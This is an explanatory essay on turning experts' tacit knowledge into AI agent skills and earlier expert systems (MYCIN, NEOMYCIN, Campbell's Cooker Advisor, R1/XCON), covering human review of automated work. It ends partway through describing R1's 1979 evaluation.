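# Turning Expert Judgment into Agent Skills: What Survives and What Is Lost

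## Tacit knowledge, agent skills and the human reviewer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for it. Since late 2025, companies have used agent skills to record how their experienced staff do a job, so that an agent can do it, or produce a first draft, the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and devised the format, reports in *Building agents with Skills* that engineers, product managers, analysts and other specialists all write skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists one public collection of more than 700,000.

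Attempts to turn expert judgment into software predate agent skills. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed doctors and engineers and turned the answers into expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human experts. Getting knowledge out of an expert, whether through interviews, observation or past work, is called elicitation. Codifying knowledge means writing it down in a form that other people, or a machine, can use without the expert. Both are difficult because experienced people have never put much of what they know into words, and may be unable to. Another difficulty arises once the skill file is in use, because someone usually still checks the output, and that reviewer's judgment came from doing the work that the agent now does.

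### What people know and cannot tell

The first difficulty is tacit knowledge, which now usually means what a person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes the passage in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. He had made the same point about keeping one's balance on a bicycle in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962).

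"Cannot" covers several different obstacles, which the British sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career distinguishing. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he defends a division into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because somebody is keeping it secret or because the expert does not realise the learner needs to hear it. The expert can explain it when asked the right question.

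Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which can be described scientifically. Polanyi gave the rule that a rider who tips by an angle α should steer a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human can ride by following that rule, though a robot with fast enough reactions might.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in one. The summary of Collins's book at Chicago Reference contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding it through traffic, which requires a sense of what other road users expect. Collins's own example is a master baker. He argues that a machine can do much of the baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He sees no way to make this third kind of tacit knowledge explicit, but allows that someone may one day find one.

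Collins developed his account of collective tacit knowledge before large language models existed, and they complicate it. The rules of language are a stock example of such knowledge, and language models have learned many of them from text without anyone writing the rules down. The author of an agent skill therefore need not explain what a courteous letter sounds like. The author may still need to explain the customs of a particular office, since few of them ever appeared in text that a model could learn from.

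### Seven laboratories and one laser

Collins came to the subject through a study of physicists. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that in the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

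Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Two attempts to learn from a go-between, who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device, failed.

Part of the trouble was rivalry, as physicists competing for the same grants answered a visitor's questions and volunteered nothing. But the laboratories with working lasers also did not know which features made them work. Collins gave the clearest example in a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021). A physicist working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, so it needed a long wire to reach the top electrode. A long wire has a high inductance (it resists sudden changes in current), and the laser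 would not fire. A physicist who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode, and that laser worked.

The electrodes had the opposite problem, because the written version contained a requirement that the job did not have. The source laboratory passed on equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods were completely successful. Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

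In 1974 Collins suspected that some of the tacit rules in any science might be impossible to formulate even in principle. Looking back, he judges that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that it will come out gradually if learner and expert keep talking. This is a more hopeful finding for anyone writing instructions. He also conceded that a new and experimental field was unusually good for showing the effect. He noted that one later article, with scale drawings and part numbers, was far fuller than its predecessors, but the first thing one American laboratory did with it was telephone its authors.

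*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether anyone at the successful laboratories knew that the short wire mattered, since nobody there was aware of it. They had copied a working design that included the short wire. The objection matters in practice because, whether or not this counts as knowledge, an interviewer would never have learned it from them. Finding it took a comparison of lasers that worked with lasers that did not.

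### How an agent skill works

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format on October 16. On December 18 the company published it as an open standard, explaining in *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem* that the same agent skill should work on other companies' systems. Two days later, the programmer Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had added agent skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent.

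Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the folder must contain one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. After that the author may write anything. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Here is an invented example for a freight company that handles claims for damaged goods:

```
---
name: freight-damage-claims
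description: Assess claims for goods damaged in transit. Use when a customer reports damage or sends photos of damaged freight.
---
1. Read the delivery receipt first. If the driver noted damage, go to step 3.
2. If the receipt is clean, ask for photos of the packaging as well as the goods.
3. Run scripts/liability_cap.py to find the most we can owe.
4. Check the claimed value against the purchase invoice.
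5. Refuse claims made over 60 days after delivery, unless references/exceptions.md applies.
6. Draft a decision letter and leave it for a claims handler to approve.
```

The agent reads the folder in stages. At startup it receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a customer writes that a piano has arrived with a cracked lid, the agent matches the message to the description and loads the six steps, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It runs the script at step 3, and opens the file of exceptions only if the claim is late. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure, and it lets a folder hold far more than the model could usefully read at once. Because the script is ordinary code, it gives the same answer every time, and the agent can run it without reading it.

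The agent therefore never opens the file if the description's wording does not match the way customers complain, even if the instructions inside are good.

A prompt is an instruction that somebody types into one conversation, and it lapses when the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025) advises turning any prompt one keeps retyping into an agent skill. A tool lets the agent do something, such as search the web or query a database, often through a connection standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol). Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent with access to a tool may still not know when to use it or what to do when it fails, and the agent skill is meant to supply that guidance. A plugin, according to Anthropic's current documentation, is an installable bundle of agent skills, connections to other software, commands and additional agents. The eleven plugins that the company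 released in *Customize Cowork with plugins* included ones for sales, finance and legal work.

Zhou and colleagues also formally define an agent skill as a triple (M, R, C), where M is the main instructions, R the supporting resources and C the conditions under which the skill applies. In the freight example, M is the six steps, R the script and the exceptions, and C the description. Zhou and colleagues hold that experts can write tacit judgment into such a file with great precision, and that the drawback is that people write slowly. The laser example suggests more caution, because experts can write down what they notice themselves doing, and the physicists had not noticed the wire.

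### Six parts of expertise

A claims handler with twenty years of experience knows more than those six steps contain. This extra knowledge is of several kinds, and codifying it can preserve any one kind while losing another.

| Part | What it is | In the freight example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | What to do, in what order | The numbered instructions |
| Reasons | Why each step is there | Crushed packaging points to a blow in transit; a broken vase in a perfect box may have been broken before it was packed |
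| Strategy | What to look at first | The receipt, because it settles many claims by itself |
| Perception | Seeing that something is wrong | The scratches in the photo look older than the delivery |
| Limits | Knowing when the rule does not apply | A hospital files late because it had to keep the crate sealed until the day of use |
| Upkeep | Revising the rule as the world changes | A new contract shortens the 60 days to 30 |

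The invented file contains the steps, some strategy in step 1, and some limits in the exceptions and the description. It leaves out the reasons, though each would have taken only a clause. Without the reason for step 2, an agent has little to go on when a customer ships a statue with no packaging at all. Reasons are mostly relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and a patient interviewer can get them. Perception is harder to get, and step 2 uses the photographs but doesn't explain how to look at them.

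Unlike the rest, upkeep is ongoing. The specification has an optional field for a version number, but it doesn't require anyone to reread the file. Whoever rereads it needs to know that the contract has changed, and usually knows because they still handle claims.

Anthropic advises skill authors to first run the agent on typical tasks, watch where it struggles, and write instructions to fill those gaps. This resembles the repeated visits and telephone calls between laser laboratories, and it should draw out relational knowledge in the same piecemeal way. However, it only brings out failures that somebody recognises. It is obvious when a laser does not fire, but much harder to spot a plausible letter refusing a claim that the company should have paid, because that takes the perception that the skill file lacks.

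### What automation leaves to people

So a lot depends on the last step of the invented file, which leaves the letter for a handler to approve. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined this kind of arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly in process plant control rooms, where an operator watches over automatic equipment.

Bainbridge argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. If the equipment fails, the operator has to take over, probably in abnormal conditions that demand more competence than usual. But competence decays without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced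 ones made it swing around the target. She warns that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring the process may now be inexperienced.

Bainbridge applies the same reasoning to judgment. People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and they acquire this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If that is right, the damage appears only when people without that experience take over. A freight company that installs its agent skill this year has reviewers who settled claims by hand for decades, and any trial it runs this year will test those people.

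Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it was a more serious problem that the company asks operators to check the work of an automatic system it installed because the system does the job better than they do.

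Not all of this transfers to an office. Nobody has to take over a damage claim within seconds, and the handler can read the agent's instructions in plain English, which partly meets Bainbridge's requirement that a computer under human supervision should decide by methods the human can follow. Her points about skills fading through disuse and the dullness of monitoring carry over more easily, especially if the agent drafts four hundred letters a day. However, her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it gives no figure for how much skill a reviewer loses or how quickly. She recommended that operators practise on the live process for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, on a simulator. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need anybody to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

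### The reviewer in the arithmetic

A small calculation shows what is at stake. The figures are illustrative.

Errors that get through = error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose that 4% of the draft letters contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of those. Then 4% × 20% = 0.8% of letters go out wrong, or 8 in every 1,000. The company then improves its agent skill, and the error rate in the drafts halves to 2%. But the reviewer, who now sees fewer errors and no longer settles claims by hand, catches only 50% of them. As a result, 2% × 50% = 1.0% of letters go out wrong, or 10 in every 1,000, so more customers receive a wrong letter than before the skill improved.

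With the error rate halved to 2%, the company gains only if the reviewer catches more than 60% of errors. At 60%, the rate of undetected errors is again 0.8% (2% × 40%). In general, the gain disappears once the share of errors missed has grown by the same factor by which the error rate fell. A smaller improvement leaves less room for detection to worsen, so if the error rate had fallen only from 4% to 3%, the reviewer would have had to catch more than about 73%.

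The detection rate can fall even if the reviewer's ability doesn't. Suppose the original 40 errors in 1,000 letters were 20 easy ones, of which the reviewer caught 19, and 20 hard ones, of which the reviewer caught 13, for a total of 32, or 80%. If the better agent skill removes exactly the easy errors, the same reviewer catches 13 out of 20, or 65%, and 7 wrong letters go out instead of 8. If the reviewer then loses a little ability and catches only 10 of the hard errors, the rate falls to 50%.

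The company would have trouble noticing that more errors reach its customers, because it can count only the errors its reviewer catches. In the example, caught errors fall from 32 to 10, which looks like progress, while the errors that reach customers rise from 8 to 10. To estimate how many errors the reviewer misses, the company would have to give a sample of approved letters to a second competent person, or plant errors on purpose and count how many the reviewer catches. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because the operator would stop trusting the system. A second reader avoids that problem, but only while the company still employs somebody who can settle a claim unaided.

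## MYCIN: medical rules without their reasons

MYCIN was a computer program that a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. It became the model for many later expert systems. The group chose the subject because many doctors prescribed antibiotics badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the group's history of the project, cites a 1972 study in which physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients receiving antibiotics and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

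A laboratory often needs one or two days to identify a bacterium, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long. So the specialist chooses a drug from partial evidence, such as the shape of the bacterium under a microscope, the patient's age and any recent surgery. The Stanford group wanted to codify that judgment for doctors who had no specialist to ask.

Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, collected the knowledge from two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. He quickly turned the rules they stated at each meeting into a working program, so that they could see what followed from them and object. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a program with 200 rules. By 1978 it had almost 500, mainly because the group had added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Here is one of the early rules, slightly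 reworded:

```
IF    the organism is gram-negative (a result from a staining test)
AND   it is shaped like a rod
AND   it is aerobic (it grows in the presence of oxygen)
THEN  it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
```

The Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that the expert attached to the rule. At +1 the conclusion is certainly true, at −1 it is certainly false, and at 0 the evidence favours neither side. The group kept the rules separate from the code that applied them, much as an agent skill sits in its own folder, so an expert could change a rule without changing the code.

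### How the program reached a conclusion

MYCIN used backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could establish it. The top rule was, roughly, that if some organism needs treatment, the program should list the suitable drugs and pick the best. To find out whether any organism needed treatment, the program looked up the rules that reach that conclusion. Under one rule, an organism needs treatment if it is causing significant disease. Under another, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood. No rule could determine where a sample had come from, so the program prompted the doctor for this information and applied the answer to the rules that depended on it.

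The same process eventually led to the Enterobacteriaceae rule. Suppose that the program already held these values for its three conditions: gram-negative 1.0, rod-shaped 0.8 and aerobic 0.6. It took the lowest of them as its belief in all three together, and multiplied that by the rule's own factor:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Now suppose that a second rule, using different evidence, supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.40 (an invented figure). MYCIN combined two positive factors X and Y with the formula X + Y(1 − X):

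0.48 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.688

The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.48 and certainty. The order of the two rules doesn't affect the total, and favourable evidence can never push it above 1.

The formula has weaknesses, several of which the group found itself. Ten weak rules with a factor of 0.2 each add up to 0.89, even if all ten reflect a single underlying fact. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the project history, describes a worse fault in the early version. Eight or nine favourable rules could raise a conclusion's factor to 0.999, but one contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would then lower it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything at or below 0.2, so that one rule cancelled all the support. The group changed the formula in about 1977, after which the same evidence gave a total above 0.99. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later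 showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe concluded that belief networks, which resemble the certainty-factor model but rest on probability theory, overcome many of that model's limitations.

The more instructive problem for anyone codifying expertise is that each certainty factor combined how likely the conclusion was, how much harm would follow from missing it, and how much the expert trusted the rule. Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "lends credence to", and all of them had to be converted into this one kind of number. In burned patients, for example, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, partly because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Someone who later read the number could not tell how much of it reflected the likelihood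 of infection and how much reflected the danger of missing it.

### Ten cases of meningitis

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose difficult and varied cases from hospital records. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from a written summary of every case, and MYCIN used the same summaries. The treatment given by the patients' own doctors brought the total to ten prescriptions per case.

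Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all hundred prescriptions. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the rater's own choice or was a reasonable alternative. The raters saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that a computer had produced some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
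|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of eighty, which is far too few to show that it was better. It is safer to conclude that it matched the specialists. The test did distinguish good prescribing from bad, since the student and the resident scored well below most of the faculty. Even the top scores were modest because specialists disagree so much on hard cases.

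According to Clancey's *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Yu and Fagan were also the main writers of the meningitis rules. The blind rating and the independent choice of cases remove most of the worry that this biased the study. The study used only ten cases, which Yu and colleagues named as its main limitation.

In each of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and most of the raters who differed wanted two drugs. MYCIN was designed to keep the number of drugs down. The patients' own doctors tended to prescribe more, and in six cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. So some of the disagreement was probably about how much risk to take, which experts can disagree about even when they know the same facts.

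The test also left out part of the specialist's work. Somebody else had already examined each patient, noticed the rash or the stiff neck, and decided what belonged in the summary. MYCIN had no perception, one of the six parts of expertise, and relied on whoever filled in the answers to supply it.

### The rule about tetracycline

These results suggested to the group that the rules might also be useful for teaching. William Clancey, a computer scientist who had joined the project in 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to take medical students through cases. If the rules contained what specialists knew, the students should have been able to learn it from the rules.

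Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) explains why this did not work. When a doctor typed "WHY?", MYCIN displayed the rule that had prompted its question, and then the rule above that one, but it could not tell a student why the rule was true.

His main example had puzzled him since his first months on the project. The rule states that a doctor should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. He understood every word of it and could not see why it was correct. Here are the steps that it skips:

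1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the child's growing bones and teeth.
3. The permanent teeth come through discoloured.
4. People regard blackened teeth as a harm.
5. The doctor should therefore choose another drug.

MYCIN contained only the first and last steps. Leaving out the steps in between did not affect its score in an evaluation, and its advice was right for ordinary patients. But a child might have a potentially fatal infection that only tetracycline will treat. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent discoloured teeth would prescribe the drug, because discoloured teeth are better than death, while a doctor who knows only the rule would have no grounds for breaking it. The reasons for a rule also show when it should not apply, so a codified version that omits them loses much of the information about the rule's limits.

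Clancey concluded that the experts mostly had not left these steps out deliberately. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or explained them slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them.

It is also hard to know how much explanation to add. One can always ask for more detail, and for tetracycline this soon leads to chemical bonding. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already accept. Most people are content to hear that the drug discolours teeth, because they already accept that this is bad.

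MYCIN also left out how its knowledge was organised. It did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium, for example. One rule for meningitis applied if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. A student might conclude that being over 17 contributes to the disease, but the rule's author had put the age first so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank alcohol. The rule format treated both conditions alike, and it did not distinguish definitions from causes, or causes from correlations that might be peculiar to one hospital.

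The third omission was strategy. In one consultation, the program asked in turn whether the patient had had neurosurgery, lived in crowded conditions or drank heavily, and several questions later whether the patient had burns. This order had no medical logic, though a student would naturally look for some. The questions came from rules 511, 533, 535 and 578, and MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order. Some of its strategy made medical sense, such as establishing that the patient had meningitis before asking whether bacteria had caused it. The rule authors had built this in through the order of the conditions inside each rule, but had not recorded why they chose that order.

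The freight-claims file also leaves out its reasons, but it would be easier to repair than MYCIN's rules. MYCIN could store a written justification with a rule but could not reason with it. A language model can read a reason in plain English and take it into account in an unusual case.

### Putting strategy back

Clancey's group rebuilt the rules as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored the medical knowledge separately from the method of diagnosis. The medical knowledge included a hierarchy of diseases, with causes labeled as common or unusual. The method consisted of meta-rules, which are rules about what to do next. Clancey worded them without naming any particular disease. For example, one meta-rule was that if a disease has unusual causes, the program should pursue them.

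If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the meta-rule sends the program to the family tree, where it finds a group of bacteria called gram-negative rods labelled "unusual causes" and adds them to its list of hypotheses. A low white-cell count would be evidence for them, but the program first asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defences, because a doctor would start with this broader question and might not need the narrower one. The order of the questions now has a reason that a teacher can state and a student can use on another disease.

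Recovering this strategy took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, who were still available only a few years later. Clancey pointed out that a physician new to MYCIN would find it hard to change one rule, a table that converted the protein level in the spinal fluid into certainty factors for four types of meningitis. The expert summarized the table by saying that a low value made him think of a virus, and a high one of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. The program did not include this summary, which anyone revising the numbers would need.

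NEOMYCIN restored the strategy and organisation but not the reasons. Clancey compared it with several other expert systems of the time and found that none of them used the causes behind their rules when reasoning. All of them would have struggled with a case he described from the San Francisco Bay Area, where people who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley caught a fungal meningitis from there because freak winds had carried the organism to them. A human expert could work that out by asking how the organism might have travelled, but a rule linking the disease to visits to the valley would have led away from the correct diagnosis.

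### Do experts follow rules at all?

MYCIN's reasoning method was simple, and the group was surprised by how well it performed. Getting the knowledge was the slow part. The program grew by about 300 rules between 1975 and 1978, or roughly two a week, although the people involved were also doing other research. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "knowledge engineering", used the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the difficulty of getting knowledge from a specialist into a program that could use it.

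The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought this misdescribed the problem. They argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that rules are for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed because an instructor said so. With experience, the driver stops consulting the rule and eventually responds directly to the road, the load and the sound of the engine, because the situation resembles thousands of earlier ones. If an interviewer insists on hearing a rule, experts can only recall the rules they used as learners. A program built from those answers should therefore reach competence at best, not expertise.

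The 1979 evaluation counts against that prediction. MYCIN consisted of rules stated by specialists, and it did as well as specialists on cases that its developers had not chosen. If the rules had been no more than memories of medical school, the program would probably have scored closer to the resident, at 45%, than to the best of the faculty. Some of the knowledge had never been in any one expert's head, since the group had also drawn on published case series and hundreds of hospital records. The program also had an advantage over humans because it checked every rule every time, including those for rare diseases.

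The evaluation does not test the brothers' claim about how experts think. The raters compared prescriptions, and two prescribers can reach the same prescription by different reasoning. MYCIN's builders never claimed otherwise. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes pressed them on whether they were modelling how physicians do think or how they ought to think, they said neither. Clancey's physicians, who followed rules they could not justify, behaved much as the brothers would have predicted. Because the cases were presented as written summaries, the evaluation also left out the stage at which recognising a situation from experience would matter most.

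Clancey later moved away from Feigenbaum's view. In 1993 he wrote that the group had imagined experts with knowledge stored in their heads, and had thought its job was to pass that knowledge on without adding anything. By then he believed the programmers and physicians had been building a new model of the medicine together. He had once labelled a printed list of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he now saw the rules as representations of what certain doctors knew. If he is right, patient interviewing alone will not remove the bottleneck, because some of the knowledge the interviewer wants does not exist until the interviewer and expert construct it.

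He also said that if he had thought this way in 1975, he would have taught with MYCIN by first showing students what the program could do. He would then have sent them to the clinic to find cases it could not handle and explain why it failed. That exercise trains the ability that a reviewer of automated work needs, and it requires real patients and a teacher who can tell when the program is wrong.

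### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The group had intended from the beginning to test MYCIN on hospital wards. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the project history, records that the group never did so and retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. It attributes the decision to unanticipated lessons about putting such a program into clinical practice, not to the quality of the advice, which it calls excellent.

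Some of the obstacles are clear from the design. The group's first idea was a program that would check prescriptions automatically and warn of bad ones, which would have meant connecting three Stanford computers, one each for the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. A program that questioned the doctor avoided this, but the doctor had to type in facts that the hospital's computers already held. The consultation that ran through rules 511 to 578 was still going at its thirty-ninth question. Physicians were also annoyed when the basic questions did not come first, so Shortliffe had to make the program start with them. Yu and colleagues listed other questions that their evaluation had not settled, including whether practising doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

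MYCIN would also have needed constant upkeep. Yu and colleagues credited part of its success to rules more recent than any textbook, and in one of the ten cases the recommended treatment had appeared only in the latest specialist journals. The program's figures on which drugs worked against which bacteria came from Stanford's laboratory, so another hospital would have had to substitute its own, and every hospital would have had to revise them as resistance spread. A Stanford research group did this work while MYCIN was a research project, but had stopped by the time the evaluation was published.

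## Expert systems at Campbell Soup and Digital Equipment Corporation

The faster an expert system's subject changes, the more upkeep the system needs. MYCIN's rules would have dated quickly on a hospital ward. During the 1980s companies applied the same technique to their own problems. Campbell Soup used it for its can-sterilising machines, which stay much the same for years. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, used it for a product range that its engineers kept expanding.

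### The soup cookers

Campbell's sterilises food in the can in large industrial cookers, and the food can spoil if a cooker malfunctions. In the mid-1980s, a wall display at The Computer Museum described expert systems in industry, including the Cooker Advisor, which Campbell's developed with help from Texas Instruments to diagnose cooker malfunctions. Accounts of the project usually identify Aldo Cimino, who was close to retirement, as the specialist whose knowledge it used.

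Diagnosing cooker faults suited an expert system. A cooker stays the same from year to year, and a fault that turns up today has probably turned up before. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, recommended a quick, exploratory programming style for applications with a small knowledge base that seldom needs to change. A single type of machine fits that description well. Once the rules for its faults are right, they should stay right for as long as the company keeps the machine, even if the specialist has left.

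Like MYCIN, a program that reasons from symptoms still needs a person to notice and describe them, and someone has to repair the cooker afterwards. If the company buys a new type of cooker, a person also has to work out how it fails, which the old rules can't do.

### Fitting a computer together

Digital let its customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. For each order, employees called technical editors checked whether the parts would run together, identified what the customer had forgotten, worked out where everything should go in the cabinets, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, describes the editors' work as a bottleneck that many earlier programs had failed to remove.

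In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started work on R1, an expert system for the job that Digital later called XCON. At first it handled only one model, the VAX-11/780. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, estimated that anyone configuring this machine needed about eight facts on each of 420 components, such as its voltage or the power it draws, or more than 3,300 facts in all. R1 looked them up in a database.

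The constraints on how parts go together were harder to collect, because much of this knowledge was not in any document. One such constraint involves backplanes, the frames that circuit boards plug into. A backplane has either four or nine slots, and the box that holds the backplanes has room for five four-slot ones. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones, but it can't take the second and third places, because the box has one power regulator for the first two places and another for the rest, and all the boards in a backplane must draw on the same regulator.

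### How R1 worked

MYCIN began with a goal and worked backward to the evidence. R1 began with the customer's order and worked forward until it had a complete machine. It kept a working memory, which at first held descriptions of the parts on the order and gradually filled with partly assembled pieces. It then repeated a short cycle:

1. Find every rule whose conditions match something in working memory.
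2. Choose one of those rules.
3. Carry out the rule's action, which changes working memory, and go back to step 1.

Each rule belonged to a subtask, and R1 did everything it could in one subtask before leaving it. If several rules matched, it preferred the most specific. These three rules, simplified from McDermott's, come from the subtask of assigning power supplies:

```
A.  IF    a module in the cabinet needs a power supply
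    AND   a power supply is available
    THEN  install the power supply

B.  IF    the module is a unibus adaptor
    AND   a power supply is available
    AND   no H7101 regulator is available
    THEN  add an H7101 regulator to the order

C.  IF    the module is a unibus adaptor
    AND   a power supply is available
    AND   an H7101 regulator is available
    THEN  install the power supply and the regulator
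```

Many of the machine's peripheral devices connect through a unibus adaptor. Suppose a customer orders one with a power supply but leaves out the regulator. Rules A and B both match, whereas only A would match for an ordinary module. B is more specific, so R1 adds a regulator to the order. On the next cycle A and C both match, and R1 applies C, installing the power supply and the regulator together. When the subtask has no work left, a general rule closes it and R1 moves on.

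The whole job consisted of six main subtasks:

| Subtask | Rules in 1980 |
|---|---|
| Check the order for mismatched or missing parts | 196 |
| Fill the processor cabinets | 87 |
| Put boards into boxes and boxes into the expansion cabinets | 256 |
| Assign connection panels | 30 |
| Lay out the cabinets and devices on the floor | 61 |
| Choose the cables | 36 |

Another 106 rules produced the diagrams, which brought the total to 772.

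R1 did the subtasks in roughly the same sequence as the experts. But people tended to assume that a customer's order was sound and dealt with problems as they met them, which sometimes meant undoing earlier work, while R1 checked the order thoroughly first and rarely had to undo anything. The exception was placing boards in boxes, a packing problem that nobody knew how to solve without some trial and error. R1 tried the ideal sequence of boards, then a nearly ideal one, then any sequence that saved space, and if all of these failed it added another box to the order. Its first attempt worked on 18 of 20 sample orders.

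The average order among the same 20 had 88 components and took about 1,050 cycles. Nearly a third of the rules applied to all 20 orders, and another third applied to none. McDermott suspected that a sample of 200 orders would have used almost all the rules. A large part of what a configurer knows therefore concerns unusual cases, and the experts had trouble passing that part on.

### "Do y, unless z"

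McDermott began with five or six days of instruction at Digital and two manuals, which he read repeatedly. The experts easily described the main subtasks and their order. They explained the steps within a subtask in the form "do y, unless z", so he asked for the usual action and then pressed for exceptions. By April 1979 he had a program of about 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly, and he guessed it contained half of what it needed.

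The experts had assured McDermott that he had heard everything relevant. But when they saw R1's attempts at harder orders, they would look at him strangely and ask how R1 could have done that. The discussion would bring out a condition that nobody had mentioned, which usually seemed "obvious" once somebody had explained it. By the end of September R1 had about 750 rules, and McDermott concluded that it had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

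He admitted that he might have been bad at asking, but thought it more likely that configurers store their knowledge in a way that makes an action's conditions hard to recall when someone names only the action. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, because the experts could explain it once a wrong answer reminded them. That made it easier to get than the reasons missing from MYCIN, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck was less severe at Digital than at Stanford, and R1 gained rules about ten times as fast.

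McDermott usually fixed a mistake by copying the rule that had caused it and adding the missing condition to the copy. Because the copy was more specific, R1 would choose it whenever the condition held. Anthropic's advice to skill authors follows the same pattern.

### From fifty orders to eighty thousand

In October and November 1979 Digital gave R1 fifty recent orders, and six experts examined the results. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that they spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the 50 configurations (76%) were right, just above the 75% he had promised. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that human configurers did not work out at all. The experts thought R1 would probably do better than people, who have lapses of attention, but nobody tested this by giving the same orders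 to human configurers.

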